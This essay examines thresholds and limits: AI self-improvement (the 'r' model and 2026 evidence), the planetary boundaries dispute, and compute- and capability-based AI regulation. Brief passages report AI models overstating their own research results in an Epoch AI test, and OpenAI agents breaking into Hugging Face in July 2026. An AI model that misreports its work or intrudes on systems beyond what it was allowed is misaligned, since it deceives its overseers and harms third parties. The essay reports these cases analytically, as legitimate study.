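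So Schaeffer and colleagues can be right about what happens inside the model, and a government that expects the harm to arrive suddenly can also be right. Gradual improvement in p does not guarantee gradual consequences, which is one reason some people argue that gradual progress could still leave humanity with a single decisive test. It is therefore useful to measure the steps as well as the finished task, because accuracy on the steps starts to rise while the score on the finished task is still near zero.

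The steep range also moves with the length of the task. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. To finish 90 per cent of the hundred-step tasks, it must get about 99.9 per cent of steps right. So no single level of accuracy marks the point at which a model becomes able to do long tasks in general.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks AI progress by estimating how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives the figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. A model released in early 2026 reached about 12 hours. The task length grew eight- to tenfold each year from 2022 to 2025, which is very fast but close to steady exponential growth, with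 no sudden break.

As with the 100 lakes, an index that averages many AI tests can rise steadily even when particular abilities improve suddenly. The average would jump only if many abilities improved rapidly at the same time. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* raises this possibility and suggests looking for it by asking which kinds of work AI systems have only recently become able to do.

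### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, they could improve the software that runs them, which would make them better researchers. However, the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month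 and a half, so progress is speeding up. The pace stays constant only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The general version uses a number called r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles for each doubling of the research effort that has ever gone into it. Software quality here means how much research the AI systems can do on a given set of computers. Let C be the cumulative research effort. In suitable units, the quality of the software is Cʳ. If AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to the quality of the software, so

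dC/dt = Cʳ

When r is 1, the rate of new effort is proportional to the effort so far. This is ordinary exponential growth, so every doubling takes the same time. For other values of r, the time C takes to double is proportional to C¹⁻ʳ. Since C is twice as large at the start of each doubling as at the start of the last, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. That is 13 per cent less time if r is 1.2 and 15 per cent more if r is 0.8.

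If the first doubling takes 12 months in each case, the next four take the following number of months.

| Doubling of effort | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 12.0 | 6.9 |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, C would double faster and faster and reach infinity in less than eight years. That cannot happen, because even the best software can get only so much out of a fixed set of computers, and r must fall towards zero as the software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all of AI research, so r could stay above 1 for a long time.

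### An exact threshold that is hard to find

In this model, r = 1 is a real threshold, because progress keeps accelerating above it and keeps slowing down below it. But crossing it makes little difference at first. In the table, the second doubling takes 10.4 months when r is 1.2 and 13.8 months when r is 0.8. If measurements of doubling times can be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, a measurement of 12 months is consistent with both values of r.

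The closer r is to 1, the longer it takes to find out whether it is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling times for r = 1.05 and r = 0.95 do not differ much until the fifth doubling, about four years after the start. By then the software would have improved greatly in both cases.

The threshold is also a poor guide to how much will change in the first year, because that depends heavily on the speed at the start. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 but the first doubling of software quality takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as good in less than a year, even though progress slows throughout. If the first doubling instead takes six months and r is 1.2, the software becomes a little over four times as good in the first year. A government that prepared only for r above 1 would not be ready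 for the faster of these two cases.

### Estimates of r

Estimating r doesn't require automated research, because human research effort also improves software. If the cumulative effort in a field doubles every 14 months and the efficiency of its software doubles every 10 months, then r is 14 divided by 10, or 1.4.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. For image-recognition software, the central estimate was 1.4, and the middle 90 per cent of the probability lay between 0.8 and 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Four of the five central estimates are above 1. If the uncertainty in the image-recognition figure is roughly symmetrical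 on a logarithmic scale, as its range suggests, the probability that r is above 1 in that field is about 84 per cent.

Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at perhaps 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They raised the estimates because measures of efficiency miss some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a model after training and entirely new abilities. Adjusting for either of these could double r, but both adjustments are rough guesses.

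There are also reasons to think that r is lower. Epoch AI measured effort in image recognition by counting the people who published papers on it, without accounting for their skill or the computing power they used. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the model of self-acceleration depends on how efficiently finished systems run. Eth and Davidson think the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates, and cite one comparison in which they did.

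Computing power is the more serious problem. Researchers need it for experiments, and the supply grew rapidly over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra computers. If, as an illustration, research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of the computing power for experiments, then doubling the number of AI researchers while computing power stays fixed raises output by only 41 per cent. The equation becomes dC/dt = Cʳᐟ², and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. The central estimate for image recognition would then fall below the threshold.

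Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that small experiments may become less informative as the best models grow. Data from a period when the supply of computers was growing cannot establish how far more efficient experiments would make up for a fixed supply, which may matter as much as r itself.

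Later work has made the model more detailed but has not supplied independent evidence for its most important number. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from putting more researchers to work at once. But its estimates, like those in Eth and Davidson's paper, draw heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues. If that study is wrong, both papers will probably be wrong in the same direction.

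### What happened in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the leading companies, so researchers could look directly for an acceleration. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

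Both findings can be true at once. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, automating half of the work would only double the speed. Automating 90 per cent would make the project ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent would make it a hundred times as fast. As with the ten-step task, most of the speedup comes from automating the last few parts, so steady progress during partial automation is weak evidence about what would follow full automation.

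Seven weeks after Argon's release, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict the report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of the computing power the company uses to develop its next models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

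Argon was one of the four models whose rapid release Kavukcuoglu was explaining, so the difference is not due to the passage of time. Decrypt reported that the company had credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI may well have helped with all four models without changing the long-run rate of progress. The four releases in five weeks could also reflect a decision to publish several versions of one system. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, whereas "a major factor" could describe almost any amount of help.

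Other evidence suggests that AI cannot yet do the most original parts of AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could invent one.

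AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail. But both tests suggest that people still supply an essential part of the work, and that the feedback in the model is therefore incomplete.

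METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used public records to compare the pace of discovery before and after January 2026. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But seven records of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 in tests on the same machine, and its recent gains look no faster.

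One of the seven comes from a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. METR counted only five improvements credited to AI, and together they made up a fairly small share of the progress. For comparison, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, a method developed by humans that cut the training time by 21 per cent in 2024. These records are evidence that AI has not yet transformed this kind of research, but they are much less informative about r, because AI did so little of the work. METR also warns that companies may be finding improvements and keeping them secret.

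In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is consistent with the less dramatic conclusion of Google DeepMind's report, since one company may be further ahead than another. But r cannot be estimated from the speed-up alone. If AI makes a laboratory's research 50 per cent faster, later gains could either come sooner and sooner or become harder to find.

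CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, reported that some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign of coming acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Evidence from 2026 has not settled which view is right. It has shown that large parts of the research can be automated before the whole process becomes much faster, which counts against the view that acceleration would begin as soon as AI wrote most of the code.

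### What would favour r above 1

The best evidence that r is above 1 would come from a laboratory where AI systems did nearly all the research on a fixed set of computers, and each doubling of cumulative effort took less time than the last. Suppose the laboratory divides the length of one doubling by the length of the one before and gets 0.87, with a typical error of 0.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, that result is about 2.6 times as probable if r is 1.2 as if it is 0.8. Three such results with independent errors would favour 1.2 by about 18 to 1. If the doublings grew longer under the same conditions, the evidence would favour r below 1.

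Faster progress would be much weaker evidence if the company had also bought more computers, because the extra computing power could explain it. The pace would also have to keep increasing after the company first deploys AI researchers, because the model predicts an initial increase for any value of r.

Until AI does most of the research, the share of the work it can do is worth tracking separately. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If those ratings approached 5 across the list while the rate of progress with fixed computing power stayed steady, the case for r above 1 would be much weaker. A proper test of that claim would also require records of research effort and computing power, which AI companies keep but outsiders rarely see.

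## Setting limits where no threshold is known: the planetary boundaries dispute

People sometimes have to set a limit before researchers have found a threshold, and there may not be one to find. The largest attempt to do this is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed in 2009 and revised in 2015 and 2023. It sets limits on nine kinds of human pressure on the Earth. Critics have complained from the start that most of these limits don't correspond to thresholds in nature, and the framework's defenders reply that they never claimed the limits did.

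### How the researchers draw a boundary

The researchers first choose a process that helps keep the Earth roughly as it has been during the Holocene, the stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. They then choose a control variable to represent it. Next they estimate a zone of uncertainty, a range of values within which they think dangerous change could begin, and set the boundary at the cautious end of that zone.

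In 2009 the zone for carbon dioxide ended at 550 parts per million. Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) end it at 450 in *Planetary Health Check 2025* and call anything above that the high-risk zone. The boundary is still 350 because it depends only on the lower, cautious end of the zone, so scientists could learn a great deal about what happens at 500 without moving it.

The evidence for a zone can include computer models, known feedbacks and possible tipping points, or it can be simply the range of values that occurred during the Holocene. A value outside that range is a reason for caution because it is unfamiliar, but it is not evidence of a threshold.

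Ocean acidification shows how much a boundary can depend on choice. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which lowers the saturation state of aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish build with. Aragonite begins to dissolve when the saturation state falls below 1, which is a real chemical threshold. The boundary is set far above that, at 80 per cent of the pre-industrial average for the world's surface water. In 2025 Sakschewski and colleagues raised their estimate of that average to 3.57, which moved the boundary up to 2.86. The present average was 2.84, so they announced that the world had crossed the boundary for the first time. If their estimate had been 3.54, the boundary would have been 2.83 and the same ocean would have been on the safe side. The ocean is becoming more acidic, but it underwent no special change at 2.86.

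### Seven of nine

Sakschewski and colleagues give the values below. For forest, aragonite and ozone, lower values are worse. Four of the processes also have a second control variable, which the table leaves out.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Loss of biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
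| Land use | Share of original forest that remains | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Freshwater change | Share of land where people have disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | None set | Above 0% |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation state | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
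| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the upper atmosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

The latest annual assessment, Planetary Health Check (2026), again counts seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. The other two, aerosols and ozone, are also the only two that improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists climate change among the four processes in the high-risk zone. Carbon dioxide had not reached 450 ppm in 2025, but climate change is in that zone because its second control variable, the total warming influence of human activity, was already about twice its high-risk value.

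Not all of the seven planetary boundaries that have been crossed are tipping points. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues listed climate change, ocean acidification and ozone depletion among the processes with a planetary threshold. They knew of no such threshold for most of the others, including land use, fresh water and biodiversity, although particular lakes or forests may have thresholds of their own.

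### Early objections

Kloor's *Advancing the Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* quotes a 2009 *Nature* editorial that praised the attempt to set planetary boundaries but called most of the exact values arbitrary. In 2012 Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, told Kloor that a single boundary for nitrogen makes little sense, because more fertiliser would help people in some regions and harm them in others. Jon Foley, who co-wrote the 2009 planetary boundaries paper, dismissed the institute's report as a mischaracterisation. Kloor observed that Foley had not answered the report's specific scientific objections.

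The following year, Barry Brook and colleagues asked in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* whether life on land could have a global tipping point. They accepted that individual ecosystems can change abruptly, but argued that the whole biosphere could do so only if ecosystems everywhere faced similar pressures and responded alike, or if changes on one continent spread strongly to the others. They found neither condition likely, and expected global change to be fairly smooth even if it consisted of many local jumps, as with the 100 lakes that turn murky at different phosphorus levels.

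Terry Hughes and colleagues replied in 2013. Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen summarise the reply in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). Hughes and colleagues said the framework had never proposed a global tipping point for the biosphere, though they also said some new research suggested one might exist. They presented evidence that ecosystems can have several stable states.

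Brook and colleagues had already accepted that local shifts occur, so the evidence about ecosystems does not count against their argument. Hughes and colleagues could consistently deny that the framework claims a global tipping point while thinking that one may exist. But a reader could reasonably have wondered which danger the biodiversity boundary was meant to prevent.

### A rate without a period

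The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm reopened the dispute with *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, published online in late 2017 and in print in 2018. They begin with the control variable, extinction rate. They argue that the term means nothing until someone says how to average it, because the rate spikes when the last member of a species dies.

If a group of 10,000 species, roughly the number of bird species, loses one species in ten years, its extinction rate in the year of the loss is 100 extinctions per million species per year, ten times the boundary. The rate is zero in the other nine years. Averaged over the decade, it is 10, exactly on the boundary.

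Montoya and colleagues also ask why the extinction rate should matter more than the total number of species lost. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they eliminated so many species that the global rate would have been exceptional even averaged over a decade. Why would the loss of species from a few islands cause a global collapse, and why would that collapse become visible only now?

The 2015 revision of the framework had meanwhile relabelled the variable "genetic diversity" and added a second one for how well ecosystems function. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm's rejoinder, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, calls genetic diversity impossible to measure for the whole planet at present and complains that the new boundary has no defined units. *A doubly frustrating exchange*, by Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, answers that the revision defines the control variable, boundary, zone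 of uncertainty and current value for every process.

The complaint about units fails for the extinction rate, which is measured in extinctions per million species per year, a unit Montoya and colleagues mention themselves. But the extinction rate is now used as a proxy for genetic diversity, so the framework needs a reason to trust the proxy and a period over which to average the rate. The estimate of the present rate also spans a factor of ten. This uncertainty hardly matters while the whole range is above the boundary, but it would make a return to the boundary very hard to confirm.

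### The fence and the cliff

Montoya and colleagues next argue that no data show a global threshold for biodiversity. They say that the extinction rate is one of two processes classified in the framework as past a tipping point, but that neither theory nor evidence supports the existence of a level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop functioning properly.

Rockström, Richardson and Steffen respond that this attacks a claim they never made. They quote the 2015 revision, which states that a planetary boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They assume that most of the nine processes, including biodiversity loss, have no global threshold. Even where they think one exists, they do not put the boundary on it. Elsewhere in the exchange, they compare a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near the cliff.

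The defenders are right about what the papers claim, but Montoya and colleagues also quote Rockström's public talks. In 2015 he called the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1989 "a very precise tipping point" in humanity's effect on the planet. The catch figures suggest overfishing, a more ordinary explanation. Landings averaged about 300,000 tons a year from the late 1880s to the late 1950s, rose to more than three times that in the 1960s, and then fell steeply. In 2017 Rockström told the World Economic Forum that the threshold was "not arbitrary" and came from "massive amounts of data".

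The defenders call the 2017 talk irrelevant and say the quoted statements had nothing to do with the framework. That is hard to reconcile with another remark the critics quote from the speaker's talks, "nobody is arguing that we got one of the nine wrong", which is surely about the nine boundaries. But he does not call them tipping points in that remark, and a theory's published definitions are better evidence of what it claims than short quotations from a talk.

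The ambiguity also appears in print. The glossary of *Planetary Health Check 2025* defines planetary boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone", but later in the report Sakschewski and colleagues compare a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a stop sign on the road before it. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the boundaries "safe operating thresholds". A reader who relied on these definitions would confuse boundaries with thresholds, which is the mistake the defenders accuse Montoya and colleagues of making.

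A fence near a cliff is a poor image for the biodiversity boundary, because it implies that a threshold exists. Montoya and colleagues reply that it gives no useful insight. The image suits the climate boundary much better, since ice sheets probably do have thresholds.

Thresholds may vary too much between ecosystems for one global number to represent them. In *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*, Newbold, Tittensor and colleagues (2020) simulated four ecosystems, from a Ugandan forest to the Libyan desert, and removed a growing share of each year's plant growth. In the forest, rapid change began only when the share passed 50 per cent. In the less productive ecosystems, it began at very low levels. When the researchers raised the share to 95 per cent and then gradually cut it to zero, three of the four ecosystems did not return to their original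 state. The simulations left out animals arriving from undisturbed land, which could have helped the ecosystems recover. But if real ecosystems differ nearly as much, a single global boundary will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### Damage up to the line

The third objection, about policy, is that if scientists call everything below a line "safe", companies and governments may feel entitled to do damage until they reach it. Montoya and colleagues add that the idea encourages the belief that human activity was once harmless, although people have been exterminating species for tens of thousands of years. They prefer concrete targets, such as the Aichi target under which governments agreed to protect 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the ocean.

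Rockström, Richardson and Steffen find it absurd that countries would make an enormous effort to return to the boundary and then go back to their old habits. They also ask why the same objection would not apply to the Aichi targets, since a government could protect 17 per cent of its land and clear the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim that planetary boundaries are uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't remove the danger. Unlike the Aichi target, which doesn't describe clearing the other 83 per cent as safe, the framework calls the space inside its boundaries a "safe operating space". Yet statistical searches for ecological thresholds have found that even weak pressures can do considerable harm.

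The aerosol boundary, for example, is based on the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres. The world is within that boundary, and so within the "safe operating space" for aerosols. The difference in haze can affect rainfall over whole regions, but it is a poor guide to the air in a particular city. Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that some regions still have serious particle pollution and that the boundary does not fully reflect the danger to health.

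Montoya and colleagues give one example of a harmful policy. To keep European forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production, advisers recommended thinning them and planting hardier trees, which endangered old forests and the species that depend on them. The case illustrates the risk of managing for a single output, but it is weak evidence against the planetary boundaries, which include limits on the loss of both forests and species.

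### A catastrophe that nobody sees

Montoya and colleagues also fear for the reputation of science. If scientists announce that humanity has passed a catastrophic limit and people notice no catastrophe, officials may stop trusting scientists.

Defenders of the planetary boundaries framework, such as Sakschewski and colleagues, reply that crossing a boundary does not imply immediate disaster, only a greater risk of serious change. This answers the charge that their prediction failed when no disaster follows a crossing. But it also means that the absence of disaster can't show whether the boundary was in the right place.

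One version of the biodiversity boundary compared the number of individual organisms left in an ecosystem with the number in its undisturbed state. Newbold and colleagues considered its zone of uncertainty, from 90 per cent down to 30 per cent, too wide to be of much use for policy. By one estimate, much of the Earth's land is already below 90 per cent, yet most ecosystems still function. The researchers conclude that either the effects are delayed or the boundary is too cautious. To find out which, someone would have to say how long the delay could be and what should happen by the end of it.

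### What the defence gives up

Almost no observation can refute a boundary that is not a threshold. Montoya and colleagues make this point in their first article: "If anything can happen, then there is no insight gained". If an ecosystem declines gradually as the pressure passes the boundary, defenders of the boundary can say that they never predicted a jump, and if it collapses, they can say that they warned of the risk.

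The defence succeeds, but only by making "The boundary is ten extinctions per million species per year" a policy limit, which is neither true nor false. The claim that risk increases beyond the boundary is still testable, but Sakschewski and colleagues say that the increase cannot yet be described precisely, so for now the claim rules out very little. The climate boundary is easier to test because researchers have published temperature ranges for the thresholds it is meant to avoid.

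A limit can be useful without a threshold, so Montoya and colleagues are wrong to treat such limits as worthless. "Arbitrary" can mean either that nothing in nature determines a limit's exact value or that nobody has a good reason for choosing it. Speed limits are arbitrary in the first sense, but there are good reasons for choosing them.

There can be good reasons to set a limit even when harm rises smoothly. Suppose each unit of phosphorus entering a lake earns the nearby farms £10,000 a year, and x units do £1,000 × x² of damage to fishing and drinking water. The net benefit is greatest at 5 units, where the farms earn £50,000 and the damage is £25,000. If the town counts the damage double because it falls on poorer people, the best limit is 2.5 units. Neither limit depends on a threshold or eliminates the damage, and the town halves the limit by changing a value judgement, without learning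 anything new about the lake.

### Ozone, over the line and back

Ozone is the one case in which scientists have measured both a crossing of the boundary and a return. The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, and chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans destroy it. Scientists measure the layer's thickness in Dobson units. One hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level, so the boundary of 277 units is a little under three millimetres.

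Rockström, Richardson and Steffen date the crossing to the late 1980s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out most of the chemicals. Steinbrecht (2026) reports that concentrations of these chemicals have been falling slowly since about 2000. The average was back above the boundary by 2025, at 285.7 units. Andersen and colleagues call the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then set on the way to recovery.

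The boundary was therefore not a point of no return, but the harm has continued since the return to the safe side. A hole in the ozone layer still opens over Antarctica every spring, and full recovery is several decades away. The hole doesn't show up in the global average, just as a polluted city doesn't show up in the aerosol measure.

Even with good instruments, the result depends on how people average the measurements. In 2025, unusual winds in the upper atmosphere left ozone over much of the northern hemisphere up to 30 units below its 1998–2008 average. The global average is less than 9 units above the boundary. Without a rule for averaging over places and years, someone could mistake a drop caused by weather for a crossing of the boundary.

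The defenders cite ozone as evidence that countries do not relax once they are back within a boundary. The case is good evidence that a recovery can last, but only weak evidence about the effect of calling a limit safe. The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that deplete ozone, rather than allowing countries to use them until ozone fell to the boundary of 277 units. It also came 22 years before the planetary boundaries framework, so scientists set the ozone boundary when they already knew most of what had happened. The case shows that governments can reverse a global pressure by controlling its causes, but not that a planetary boundary persuaded them to do so.

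### How to choose a line openly

A limit that people have chosen is legitimate only if they admit that they chose it. The 2009 paper met this condition by acknowledging that a "safe" distance depends on how societies deal with risk. The word "threshold" in later glossaries obscures the choice. In a response to Rockström, Robinson and Maggs repeat the warning that researchers' value judgements can pass for scientific facts. Citizens have little hope of disputing a value judgement that looks like a measurement.

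It also matters who chose the limits. Natural scientists are well placed to estimate what might happen at each level of nitrogen, but they have no special authority to decide how much a poor farmer's harvest should count against a dead zone in the sea. An article in edie, an environmental trade publication, objects that leaving global limits to experts bypasses the negotiation that such trade-offs require. It quotes Steffen, Rockström and Robert Costanza as saying that the world will eventually need an institution with authority above individual countries to ensure that people respect the boundaries. The more power such an institution had, the less acceptable it would be for scientists alone to decide how much risk everyone must accept.

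That tolerance for risk should be stated as a number where possible. In the lake example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units of phosphorus. A town that accepts a 10 per cent chance of murky water can set its limit at 60, and one that accepts 1 per cent must set it at 51. The planetary boundaries rule would set the limit at the cautious end, 50, which means accepting no chance at all. That may be wise when the loss would be permanent, but it is still a choice, and how demanding it is depends on what people must give up to stay below the limit.

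Finally, whoever sets the limit should say what harm remains below it. Sakschewski and colleagues describe how the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, did this for warming in 2023. The commission set a "safe" boundary of 1.5 °C to avoid irreversible changes to the planet, and a separate "just" boundary of 1.0 °C because vulnerable communities suffer severe harm before warming reaches 1.5 °C. The boundaries differ because of whom they are meant to protect, and from what, not because of a disagreement about the climate.

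## Setting limits on AI by capability, compute or pace

Nobody knows at what amount of computing power or what test score an AI system becomes dangerous, but governments and companies have set limits. Some laws base their limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Companies' safety frameworks name abilities that a model must not have without extra protection. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on pace, which would hold developers at one level until they had shown they were ready for the next.

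The table compares the main examples. Each company's framework covers several dangers, and the table gives one from each. It also gives dates, because companies revise these documents often.

| Limit | What it measures | Where the line is | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, and duties to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
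| California's SB 53 (2025) | Operations used in training, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Anthropic's policy (as of May 2025) | Help with building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Significant" help to people with basic technical training | Stronger protection against misuse and theft |
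| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Speed of AI research | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Speed of AI research | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | A review of the case that the model is safe |
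| Altman and Brockman's proposal (November 2026) | Perplexity, a score for predicting text | Not yet chosen | No further advance until developers show enough safeguards |

### Counting operations

Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the European limit in 29 days and the Californian limit in 290 days. A company can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

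Neither law forbids companies from exceeding its computing-power threshold. European law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, but the company may try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate models that used less computing power as posing a systemic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

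There is little evidence for the exact numbers. An American executive order in October 2023 used the figure of 10²⁶ operations to single out models trained with more compute than any known model had used. Nobody had seen a model's behaviour change at that amount.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that training efficiency has been improving faster than earlier research suggested. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a third of that next year and less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. Lowering the limit tenfold would therefore delay the problem by about two years.

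Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he blamed reliance on this limit for the rules not covering an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the stricter limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently, and this makes the recommendation more credible than one that mainly burdened other companies.

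The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors watching large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such agreements assume dangerous training needs a large, visible cluster of chips. A reply notes that McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. But if a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ operations today, smaller and less visible clusters will soon be able to train its equal.

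Laws that count training compute can also miss other sources of capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were assuming that capability came mainly from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, while companies were turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. SB 53 partly addresses this by including later training in its total, but no count of training operations includes the computing power used when customers run the model.

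### Naming a dangerous ability

Capability thresholds are meant to measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. To test for this ability, a developer could ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

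These are policy limits too, because the amount of help a model gives can rise gradually and someone has to decide how much counts as "significant". OpenAI's limit on research speed is more precise than Google DeepMind's because it uses a number, "a fifth of the time", instead of "substantially". But it still requires a judgement about which two models are a generation apart.

The companies have changed which risks they track and what they promise. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, preferring to handle it through its usage policies. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

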